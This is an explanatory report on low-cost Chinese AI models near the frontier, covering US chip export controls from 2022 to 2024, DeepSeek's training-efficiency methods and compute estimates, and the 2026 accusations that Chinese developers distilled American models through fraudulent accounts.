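# Low-cost AI models close to the frontier: their effect on export controls and the pace of development

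## What these models are, and what the chip rules restrict

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that anyone could download for free. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. The American company OpenAI had introduced this kind of model four months earlier with o1, and Sheehan and Winter-Levy (2025), in *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money*, judged R1 roughly equal to o1. DeepSeek claimed that training cost less than $6 million, a figure that almost certainly excludes data centres, chip purchases and staff. The news threw US stock markets into turmoil. The release also started an argument about whether US restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, by then more than two years old, were working.

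A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given date, and a frontier-adjacent model can do what frontier models could do some months earlier. DeepSeek (2025) dates V3, its general-purpose model, to 26 December 2024. In the two years since then, DeepSeek and other companies, most of them Chinese, have kept releasing models like R1 that match American ones some months later and often cost less to use. These models bear on two policy questions, namely whether US export controls (rules that require a government licence to send listed goods or technology abroad) achieve anything, and how fast the leading companies will advance.

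### Compute, tokens and weights

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training is the computation that sets those numbers, and inference is the computation that uses them to answer a request. For example, the Shanghai company MiniMax began training M4, which it unveiled on 3 December 2026, with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the procedure strengthens the behavior that scored well. MiniMax says M4's reinforcement learning used 20% as much compute as its pre-training. For inference, the company says one Huawei Ascend 950DT chip produces 1,589 tokens (fragments of text) a second while each user receives 100 a second, according to *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips as domestic computing advances* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.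 At that rate, one chip serves about sixteen people at once.

Training involves a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, the developer runs the model repeatedly on practice tasks, and MiniMax reports that reinforcement learning and evaluation together take 30–40% of its research and development compute. So a chip that is good only at inference still helps a company build its next model.

Compute is the processing power used for training or inference. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, or in chip-hours. A thousand chips running for a day make 24,000 chip-hours. Besides arithmetic speed, a useful chip needs memory that can supply data quickly, usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacked next to the processor. It also needs fast links to other chips, because developers have to spread a large model over many of them. Huawei's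 950DT has 13% of the peak arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GB300 but half its HBM capacity. Successive US rules have targeted links, arithmetic speed and memory in turn.

Companies sell inference by the token, which DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* defines as the smallest unit of text that a model recognises, such as a word, a number or a punctuation mark. The price per token is higher for the text the model writes than for the text a user sends. The vendor Yotta Labs (2026) lists DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens outside peak hours. At those prices, a request with a 10,000-token document and a 2,000-token answer costs about a quarter of a cent.

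The intermediate steps of a reasoning model count as output, as Exame's *Alibaba lança Qwen4-Max, nova IA que interpreta imagens e vídeos* (2026) notes for Alibaba's latest model. A model with a low price per token can therefore cost more per task than one with a high price if it uses many more tokens. Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* reports an early independent test in which GLM-5.4, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, used about fifteen times as many tokens as Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

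An open-weight model is one whose parameters the developer publishes, so others can run it on their own machines and adapt it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. Compressing them to half a byte each still leaves 1.4 terabytes, which IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* describes as too much for a single consumer machine. Those with servers gain most from open weights. Revolut, a British financial company, had 2,000 engineers programming with Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.3 on its own hardware, according to Xataka. Open weights can also come with conditions. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that a company must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if it offers the model to others as a service and bills more than $20 million a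 year.

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields, and it rises as methods improve. A language model stores data about every token it has already processed, and this data fills up HBM. MiniMax says M4's new attention mechanism (the part of the network that relates each token to the ones before it) cuts this data to a quarter of its previous size and lets the model generate output eight times as fast. The company also claims that M4 on Huawei's chip reaches three times the total throughput of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 on the GB300. Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026) rightly points out that this compares two different models, so it doesn't show that Huawei's chip is better. If MiniMax's numbers hold up, they illustrate how better methods can raise capability under a fixed limit on chips. Once someone publishes these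 methods, American developers can use them too, and they have more chips to apply them to.

### Close to the frontier, and cheap

Capability lag is the number of months between a frontier model reaching some level and a follower matching it. R1 matched o1 after about four months. The measured lag depends on the test, sometimes heavily. Judged by Terminal-Bench 4.0 alone, a test of command-line tasks, K3.1 Pro has hardly any lag. Moonshot's own results put it at 65.7%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 58.2%. But on a sister test of scientific tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 38.1% and Astra 68.1%.

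A model's price partly reflects how efficiently its developer can run it, but also how much profit the developer wants and how badly it wants customers. DeepSeek charges double for V4.1 Flash at peak hours, though the model is no more capable then. Tencent, another Chinese company, is charging half the list price for its Hy4 model until the end of 2026, according to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*.

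Some models, such as MiniMax's M4, are cheap but clearly behind the frontier. M4 costs $0.80 per million input tokens and $3.10 per million output tokens, and MiniMax admits that it lags well behind the best models outside China. Others, such as Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, are close to the frontier on some tests but not especially cheap. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Robert Lea, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst cited by Mediasat, calculates that M4's output tokens cost 69% less than those of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, which implies that OpenAI charges about $10 per million, the same as Moonshot.

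The policy debate confuses low prices with closeness to the frontier because R1 had both. Low prices threaten American companies' revenue whether or not Chinese models are catching up. Chip controls are meant to limit what China can build and how widely it can deploy it, and prices are weak evidence of either.

### The developers

Six Chinese developers come up throughout the dispute. Their main models in early December 2026 were these:

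- DeepSeek sells V4-Pro, on general release since 13 August, and the smaller V4.1 Flash, which it last updated on 17 October. The company says that the update completes tasks faster and with shorter outputs, as Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026) reports.
- Moonshot AI sells Kimi K3.1 Pro. It put the model on sale in late October and published the weights in early November.
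- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters and closed weights, unlike earlier Qwen flagships, according to Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*.
- Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.4 in November through its subscription for programmers. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) lists image understanding among the additions.
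- MiniMax sells M4 and hopes to publish the weights within weeks, after safety reviews.
- Xiaomi, the phone maker, released MiMo-V2.6-Pro and a smaller Flash version in September with open weights, as TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning* (2026) reports. They replaced the V2.5 models on Xiaomi's own service the next month, at unchanged prices, according to IT之家's *小米 MiMo-V2.5-Pro 模型今日下线，替换为 V2.6-Pro 后将支持多模态理解* (2026).

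Chinese developers release their model weights less reliably than they did when R1 came out. Besides Alibaba's decision on Qwen4-Max, Z.ai has said it will publish the weights of GLM-5.4 only after it finishes hardening the model against misuse, and has set no date. Xataka sees the safety argument as an excuse, and thinks Z.ai is now well enough known to charge for its models. Both companies still give away smaller models, including Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, published on 4 December.

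The obvious comparison outside China is Mistral, a French developer that also competes on low prices and open weights. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 model in the same week that Moonshot released those of K3.1 Pro. Mistral can buy Nvidia's best chips, and the policy dispute is almost entirely about China.

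### The US chip rules of 2022 to 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls. Its rules set technical thresholds for AI chips, and a seller needs a licence to ship a chip above the threshold to China. In most cases, BIS's default is to refuse the licence.

The first of these rules, issued on 7 October 2022, covered a chip only if it met both of two thresholds. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on, had to reach 4,800, and it had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The same rule restricted equipment for making advanced chips and barred Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence. BIS said it wanted to keep American technology out of Chinese weapons development,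 military planning and mass surveillance.

Nvidia's H100, then its best AI chip, easily exceeded both thresholds. For the Chinese market, Nvidia made the H800, which had the same arithmetic speed but slower links between chips, cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second. The rule covered only chips that exceeded both thresholds, so the H800 needed no licence. The slower links should have hurt most in training, where thousands of chips constantly exchange partial results. Thibaut (2025), in *What DeepSeek's breakthrough says (and doesn't say) about the 'AI race'*, thought DeepSeek might have done most of R1's training on H800s by making better use of the bandwidth they had.

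On 17 October 2023 BIS closed this gap. It dropped the threshold for links and kept the arithmetic measure, now called total processing performance (TPP). It also added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop sellers from avoiding the rule by offering many small chips instead of a large one. A chip now needed a licence if its TPP reached 4,800, or if its TPP reached 1,600 and its performance density reached 5.92. For a band of weaker chips, sellers had to notify BIS before shipping to China. The H800's TPP was about 15,800, so its legal sales ended that autumn, about seven months after they began. BIS also extended the licence requirement to more than forty other countries because it worried that Chinese buyers would get chips through them.

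Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new limits. For chips with the H20's density of about 2.9, the notification band began at a TPP of 2,400, and the H20's TPP is 2,368. That is about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, which makes the H20 a poor chip for pre-training a large model. But the 2023 rule had no threshold for memory, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's, at 4 terabytes a second against 3.35. Writing out an answer token by token depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic speed, so the H20 was a good chip for inference. Nvidia could sell it without a licence until April 2025.

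On 2 December 2024, BIS began to require licences for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) shipped as a separate component and for 24 more types of chip-making equipment. It also added 140 organisations, mostly Chinese, to its Entity List, which names buyers that exporters may not supply with controlled goods without a licence. BIS said its aim this time was to slow China's own production of advanced chips, which it tied to future weapons and military AI. The licence requirement did not cover HBM already mounted in a finished processor, so the H20 was again exempt. The effect on Chinese chipmakers seems to have been more lasting. Two years later, MiniMax described HBM capacity as a primary constraint on its work and attributed this partly to the limited supply inside China.

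DeepSeek released R1 seven weeks after the December rule, too soon for the rule to have affected it. Even the older rules had had little time to work. Sheehan and Winter-Levy point out that the controls only began to have a real effect in October 2023, and that DeepSeek bought most of its training chips while their sale was still legal. Thibaut adds that Chinese data centres were still running on tens of thousands of chips from before the restrictions, and that Chinese AI researchers expected the shortage to show only a couple of years later, when those chips needed replacing.

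## How a capable model is trained with little compute

The figure of less than $6 million that alarmed investors in January 2025 is the estimated compute cost of training V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. DeepSeek calculated it in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) by multiplying chip-hours by an assumed rental price.

### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek counted 2,664,000 H800 chip-hours for pre-training, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 for post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. The total of 2,788,000 chip-hours comes to $5.576 million at $2 per chip-hour, and would take DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips about 57 days.

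This total is a fair account of one training run, but it leaves out much of the cost of producing a model like V3. DeepSeek states that the total excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which developers change or remove one component at a time to see what it contributes. It also excludes salaries. The rental price is notional because DeepSeek trained on its own cluster, and an owner also pays for idle chips. At $2 an hour, 2,048 chips cost about $36 million a year, and V3's run took less than two months. DeepSeek reports that it never had to go back to an earlier saved state during V3's training, so the final run wasted little, but there may have been abandoned attempts before it. The 5,000 hours reported for post-training are probably too low as well, since DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the outputs of a model from the R1 series, and that figure can hardly include that model's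 training.

In January 2025 the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis put DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, including well over $500 million for AI chips. That equipment also served years of research and several other models, so V3 cost more than $5.6 million but less than $1.6 billion.

Other companies' accounts give a rough idea of what V3 cost to develop. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, has compared the cost of final training runs with total spending on research compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. It matched each period's spending to the models released a quarter later, because companies pay for research months before a model comes out. Only a small part of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final runs; the rest went to experiments and unreleased models. If V3's final run used between a tenth and a quarter of its total research compute,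 the whole effort cost roughly $22–56 million at rental prices. This is a guess by analogy, but it is probably better than either of the famous numbers.

### Mixture of experts

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them to process each token. This is the biggest reason its training took so little compute.

In an ordinary ("dense") network, every token goes through every parameter. A mixture-of-experts network splits its feed-forward layers, which hold most of the parameters, into many small sub-networks called experts. In V3, each such layer has 256 experts. A router scores the experts for each token, and the eight with the highest scores process it. The layer then adds their outputs, weighted by the scores, to the output of a shared expert that processes every token.

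By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the weights. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pre-training took about

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

This total number of operations can also be used to check DeepSeek's reported chip-hours. Spread over 2,664,000 hours, it requires each H800 to do about 340 trillion operations a second, around a sixth of the chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. That speed is quite achievable, so these figures give no reason to think that DeepSeek hid a larger run.

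A dense model with 671 billion parameters would have needed 18 times as many operations as V3, but this exaggerates the saving because a smaller dense model could match V3. A fairer comparison is with Llama 3.1 405B, a dense open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024 and trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. V3 beat the other open models in DeepSeek's tests with less than a tenth of that compute, though data and training methods also account for some of the difference.

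Google researchers had already published versions of mixture of experts in 2017 and 2021. DeepSeek introduced smaller, more numerous experts and a better way of spreading tokens evenly among them. If the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, which tends to make the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small adjustable number to each expert's score when the router chooses, lowering it after each step if the expert received too many tokens and raising it if it received too few. The adjustment does not affect the weights used to combine the experts' outputs.

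The mixture-of-experts method reduces the arithmetic a model needs but not the memory. The system must still store all 671 billion parameters, usually across many chips, and send every token to the chips that hold its experts.

### Multi-head latent attention

For each token, each attention layer of a model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. To write the next token, the model compares the latest token with all the earlier keys and blends the corresponding values. Caching the keys and values avoids recomputing them, but the cache grows with every token.

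DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) replaces each token's stored keys and values with one much shorter vector, plus a small extra piece that records position. Learned matrices turn the short vector back into keys and values when needed. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper about running DeepSeek's models on Huawei servers, reports that MLA shrinks the cache of keys and values by up to 93.3%. A chip can then serve more users at once or handle longer texts.

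MLA does little to reduce the cost of pre-training, during which the model generates no text. It helps with reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference. DeepSeek invented MLA and introduced it with V2 in May 2024, so it was still new when V3 came out. Others had already shrunk the cache by letting several attention heads share keys and values, but less drastically. Competitors quickly adopted MLA. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes an attention design similar to V3's.

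### Eight-bit arithmetic

Developers mostly train models with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix multiplications in 8 bits, which in theory doubles their speed and halves the memory for intermediate results.

However, an 8-bit floating-point number covers a narrow range. The usual remedy is to scale a whole block of numbers so that the largest one fits, but one outlier can then push the rest towards zero. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in much smaller groups, with 128 intermediate values or a 128-by-128 square of weights in each, so that an outlier would affect only its own group. The H800 also keeps only about 14 bits of the running total when it adds up 8-bit products, which led to errors of nearly 2% in DeepSeek's test with sums of 4,096 products. DeepSeek therefore moved the running total into 32-bit storage after every 128 products.

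DeepSeek trained V3 largely in 8-bit precision but kept the most sensitive parts, including attention, the router and the output layer, in higher precision, so the saving over 16-bit training was less than half. On two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the 8-bit method kept the training error within 0.25% of the 16-bit result.

Researchers had tried low-precision training before, and 8-bit inference was already common. DeepSeek claims to have been the first to show that low-precision training works for a model of this size. Any advantage from this was bound to be temporary, because Nvidia's Blackwell chips handle numbers scaled in small groups directly in hardware.

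### Working around slow links

Mixture of experts generates a lot of traffic between chips, and the H800's links were slow. V3's experts were spread over eight servers at a time, each with eight chips. DeepSeek found that moving tokens between servers took about as long as the computation itself, so chips that did one and then the other would have been idle about half the time.

DeepSeek used a schedule called DualPipe to reduce the time its chips spent waiting for communication. It splits each chunk of work into four parts: attention, sending tokens to their experts, the experts' computation, and collecting the results. It then runs two chunks side by side, one for making predictions and the other for computing corrections, and offsets them so that one computes while the other communicates. According to DeepSeek, nearly all communication then overlaps with computation.

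DeepSeek also reduced the traffic between servers. Chips in the same server exchange data over Nvidia's NVLink, which DeepSeek says runs at 160 gigabytes a second, while data travels between servers at 50 gigabytes a second. (The 400 gigabytes a second in the H800's specification counts traffic in both directions.) DeepSeek limited the router to experts on at most four servers for each token. The token crosses the slower network once per server, and NVLink then carries it to the right chips. DeepSeek calculates that V3 could use 13 experts per token instead of eight without adding communication overhead.

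For these workarounds, DeepSeek set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processor groups (about 15%) to manage the traffic, and its engineers had to write part of the code in a language close to the machine's own instructions. DualPipe is mainly an improvement on earlier published schedules. The work was worth doing mainly because the links were slow, so a company with unrestricted H100s would have had less reason to do it.

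DeepSeek took the idea further with its 2026 V4 models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) includes a formula for how fast the links need to be. For V4-Pro, one gigabyte a second of bandwidth is enough to keep communication from slowing about 6.1 trillion operations a second of computing, and faster links bring little benefit. DeepSeek's new software for overlapping communication and computation ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives on general inference, and up to 1.96 times as fast on work such as reinforcement learning. DeepSeek tested it on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

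### Reinforcement learning and R1's $294,000

To make a reasoning model, DeepSeek started with the base version of V3, before post-training, and gave it problems with answers that a program could check, such as mathematics and coding tasks. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem, and the program scored them. DeepSeek then adjusted the weights to make answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. This technique, group relative policy optimization, does not require training a second network to predict how well the model should do, as older methods do. People also do not have to write worked solutions for the model to learn from.

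During training, the first result, R1-Zero, went from solving about 16% of problems on a hard American mathematics competition to more than 70%. Its answers also got longer, but they were often hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek generated a set of cleaner examples, trained the base model on them and applied reinforcement learning again.

In September 2025, DeepSeek reported in *Nature* what it cost to train R1 from V3. Training R1-Zero took 101,000 H800 chip-hours, creating the training examples took 5,000, and training R1 took 41,000. At the same notional $2 an hour, the total is $294,000. That excludes the V3 training run, which cost 19 times as much, and DeepSeek's preliminary experiments on smaller models.

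DeepSeek turned V3 into R1, a model roughly equal to o1, with a little more than 5% extra compute. This was partly a matter of timing. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in a January 2025 essay that every company was then spending little on reinforcement learning, and that at this early stage an extra million dollars bought large gains. OpenAI had shown with o1 that the approach worked, but had not published its method. DeepSeek had introduced its own technique in an early 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning, and the novelty of R1 was a public method that worked on a large model.

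Reinforcement learning has since come to use more compute. MiniMax puts it at 20% of pre-training compute for M4, about four times R1's share. Moonshot trained Kimi K3, its flagship of July 2026, in 51 million sandboxes (isolated virtual machines in which a model can run programs and see the results), according to the newsletter article *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*.

### The 2026 models

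DeepSeek and Moonshot have given enough detail about several models to estimate the compute used in their final pre-training runs with the same rule of thumb. The last column is approximate and leaves out post-training and the compute used for attention over long texts.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
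| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash (2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

V4-Flash is the best evidence that models have become more efficient. Its pre-training took about a quarter fewer operations than V3's, and it uses about a third as many parameters per token. In DeepSeek's own tests of the base models, it beat V3.2, a later model of the same size as V3, on 17 of 24 benchmarks, tied on one and lost on six. The losses included one of the coding tests (56.8% against 63.9%) and a set of competition mathematics problems (57.4% against 60.5%). The improvement was largest on tests of knowledge and on long documents. DeepSeek credits better data as well as a better design, and V4-Flash was trained on more than twice as much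 text as V3.

V4 saves compute mainly when people use it with long texts. It goes beyond MLA by merging the cache entries of neighbouring tokens. Some layers merge every four tokens into one entry, and a quick search then picks out the most relevant entries. With a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro searches about 250,000 of these entries and uses 1,024. Other layers merge every 128 tokens into one entry and use all of the results, about 7,800 for a text of that length. Both kinds of layer also keep the most recent 128 tokens in full, because nearby words usually matter most. DeepSeek says that at this length V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations that V3.2 needs to write a token and 10% of the cache, even though V4-Pro has a third more active parameters. For V4-Flash, the figures are 10% and 7%.

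DeepSeek also replaced the usual algorithm for updating the weights during training with Muon, which an independent group published in 2024 and Moonshot adapted to large models. Moonshot found that Muon trains a substantially better model with the same compute and model size. The two rivals have now each adopted a major method from the other, so compute savings at one company have soon spread to the other.

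V4 was harder to train than V3. DeepSeek reports sudden jumps in the training error, which returning to an earlier state of the model fixed only temporarily. Its engineers eventually found two techniques that suppressed them. Post-training was also more complicated. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models for mathematics, coding, agent tasks and following instructions, and then trained a single model to imitate them all. The 5,000 GPU hours listed for V3's post-training would be far too low for a model made this way.

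Moonshot AI claims in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), that K3's "overall scaling efficiency", or how much the model improves for a given amount of compute, is about 2.5 times K2's. The company attributes this to better data and three design changes. Most attention layers now keep a fixed-size summary of earlier text instead of a growing cache, each layer can choose which earlier layers to draw on, and the mixture of experts is sparser, with each token using 16 of 896 experts. Moonshot doesn't explain in the post how it measured the gain, so the figure is best read as the company's estimate of its own work.

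Moonshot used its efficiency gains to train a bigger model. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the abstract of its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), lists 104 billion active parameters, more than three times as many as K2 has. If Moonshot trained K3 on as many tokens as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, pre-training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, six times as many as for DeepSeek's V3.

Final training runs have therefore grown, but they are still small by American standards. At V3's speed and rental price, V4-Pro's pre-training would have cost about $16 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. V4-Pro used about half as many operations as GPT-4 and a fiftieth as many as Grok 4.

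The developers trained with little compute out of necessity. "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute," Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said at the World Economic Forum in 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Epoch AI calculates in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined. This gap affects experiments as well as final training runs, since developers find out which methods work by trying many that don't.

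### How much of the saving was expected

A model of a given quality takes less compute to train every year, whoever develops it. The most widely cited estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), which used results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard text-prediction tests. It found that the compute needed to reach a fixed score halved about every eight months, a gain of nearly three times a year. The uncertainty is wide, with halving times from five to 14 months, or gains from 5.3 to 1.8 times a year. An older OpenAI study of image recognition found a gain of about 1.7 times a year. Amodei guessed in his January 2025 essay that the rate had risen to about four times a year.

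V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4. The central estimate of Ho and colleagues predicts that the compute needed for a model of GPT-4's quality would fall by a factor of about six in that time, with a range from three to 18. V3 used 6.4 times fewer operations than the estimate for GPT-4 and was also a better model, scoring 88.5% against 86.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. It was therefore somewhat ahead of the central estimate but well within the range.

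V3 looks much better when compared with Meta's Llama 3.1. V3 used more than 11 times less compute, although Llama was only five months older. The trend predicts a reduction of about 1.5 times over that period. But Llama was well behind the best available methods, since Meta had chosen a dense design because it was simpler to train.

Amodei compared V3 with his own company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he said had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He put the gap between the two models at about 7 to 10 months. Given the trend of falling training costs and V3's weaker performance, he concluded that an eightfold lower cost would have been normal. He was a competitor arguing for tighter export controls in the same essay, and outsiders can't check his cost figure, but the estimate for GPT-4 also supports his conclusion. DeepSeek's low cost was roughly in line with the trend, and the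 surprise was that a Chinese company with restricted chips achieved it.

That is still an achievement, because the trend consists of inventions like MLA, which someone has to make. The estimates also miss a good deal of recent progress. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and reinforcement learning like that used to train R1 hardly affects those scores, so the rate of progress for reasoning models may well be higher.

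Moonshot's claim for K3 also fits the pattern, since an efficiency gain of 2.5 times in the year between K2 and K3 would be slightly below the central estimate. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Kimi K3* that K3's preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch AI's index of general capability falls exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. He thinks K3's practical performance may be about what one would expect from a Kimi model of that size. If so, Moonshot needed both the efficiency gain and a model almost three times as large to keep improving at the usual pace.

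## Training on the outputs of stronger models

Chinese developers can also save compute through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model (the teacher) many questions and tasks, throws out the bad responses and trains its own model (the student) to predict the good ones token by token. Since February 2026, American companies and officials have accused most of the leading Chinese developers of doing this covertly on a very large scale. There is fairly good evidence that they did, though nearly all of it comes from the accusers. There is much less evidence that distillation explains why Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months.

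### What a student model learns

Researchers first used the word "distillation" for a narrower technique, training the student to match the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. Companies that sell access to a model don't reveal all those probabilities, so their competitors have to work with the text alone. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, describes training on that text as a kind of synthetic data, or training text that a model wrote, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

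The most useful outputs to train on are a reasoning model's intermediate steps. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested this with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the model solved 0.8% before further training and 3.4% after training on questions and final answers. After training on reasoning written by GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, it solved 52–55%. The reasoning helped much less on MATH, a set of competition problems, where the model went from 1% to 11% with answers alone and to 12–16% with reasoning. The starting scores are so low that the model was probably not formatting its answers properly, so some of the gain may come from learning the format.

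Distillation saves compute because the student doesn't have to find solutions by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, the developer uses compute on every attempt the model makes, including failed ones. American companies now spend more than half their computing resources on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, an Economist article carried by Hindustan Times. A competitor can buy the finished solutions instead. Lambert calls distillation a shortcut to more compute, since the teacher's owner runs the chips. He thinks a Chinese company can get access to a banned American service far more easily than it can smuggle in tens of thousands of chips.

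Training on a stronger model's outputs works poorly for long tasks. The student sees only the path the teacher took, so its own mistakes put it in situations the examples don't cover. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) applies this known weakness of imitation learning to language models. If a student goes wrong at 1% of steps and can't recover, it will finish a 10-step task 90% of the time but a 200-step task only 13% of the time.

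Reinforcement learning can repair this, because the model practises on its own attempts, but the developer then has to supply the compute itself. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, therefore treats distilled data as a cheap way to get a model to solve some problems, with reinforcement learning producing most of the later gains. Starting with distilled data is optional, since DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without any reasoning examples.

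### Distilling one's own model or a competitor's

Companies routinely distil their own models, usually to make smaller and cheaper versions. DeepSeek raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8% by training it on 800,000 examples from its strongest model. Lambert thinks distillation inside Anthropic helps explain why the mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once better than the larger Claude Opus. If so, a distilled model can sometimes outperform the model it learned from.

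Distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the model's terms of use. OpenAI restricts the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic does so unless it has given permission. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China. But distillation itself isn't illegal, as Reuters notes in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times.

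Some of the Chinese work was done openly. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and using them to build 10,750 bilingual examples for training an Alibaba model. American academics and small developers also trained on the outputs of commercial models, and Lambert says no company has acted against the small developers. The dispute is mostly about how extensively developers do this and whether they conceal it.

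### The allegations of 2026

OpenAI began raising concerns about DeepSeek privately soon after R1 came out. DeepSeek answered in the peer-review file published with its *Nature* paper in September 2025. It said R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web text used to train V3 would have included some AI-generated material.

In a memo to the US House select committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models and said it had detected new, disguised methods of getting around its defences, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026).

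Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of another 28.8 million exchanges, and on 10 September its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven Chinese developers.

| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
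|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | 151 million (May–July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May–July) |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | not named | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count |
| SenseTime | not named | no count |

In February, Anthropic said it had identified the companies through internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same users. The details of some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In September, Anthropic said Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed some of their own customers' requests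 to Claude without telling those customers, and had kept responses for training.

This evidence is detailed and hard to explain innocently, but Anthropic described it without publishing the underlying records. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, warns in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that nobody has independently verified the counts. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter. It supports chip controls, and it argued in February that people who took Chinese progress as proof that the controls had failed were overlooking distillation.

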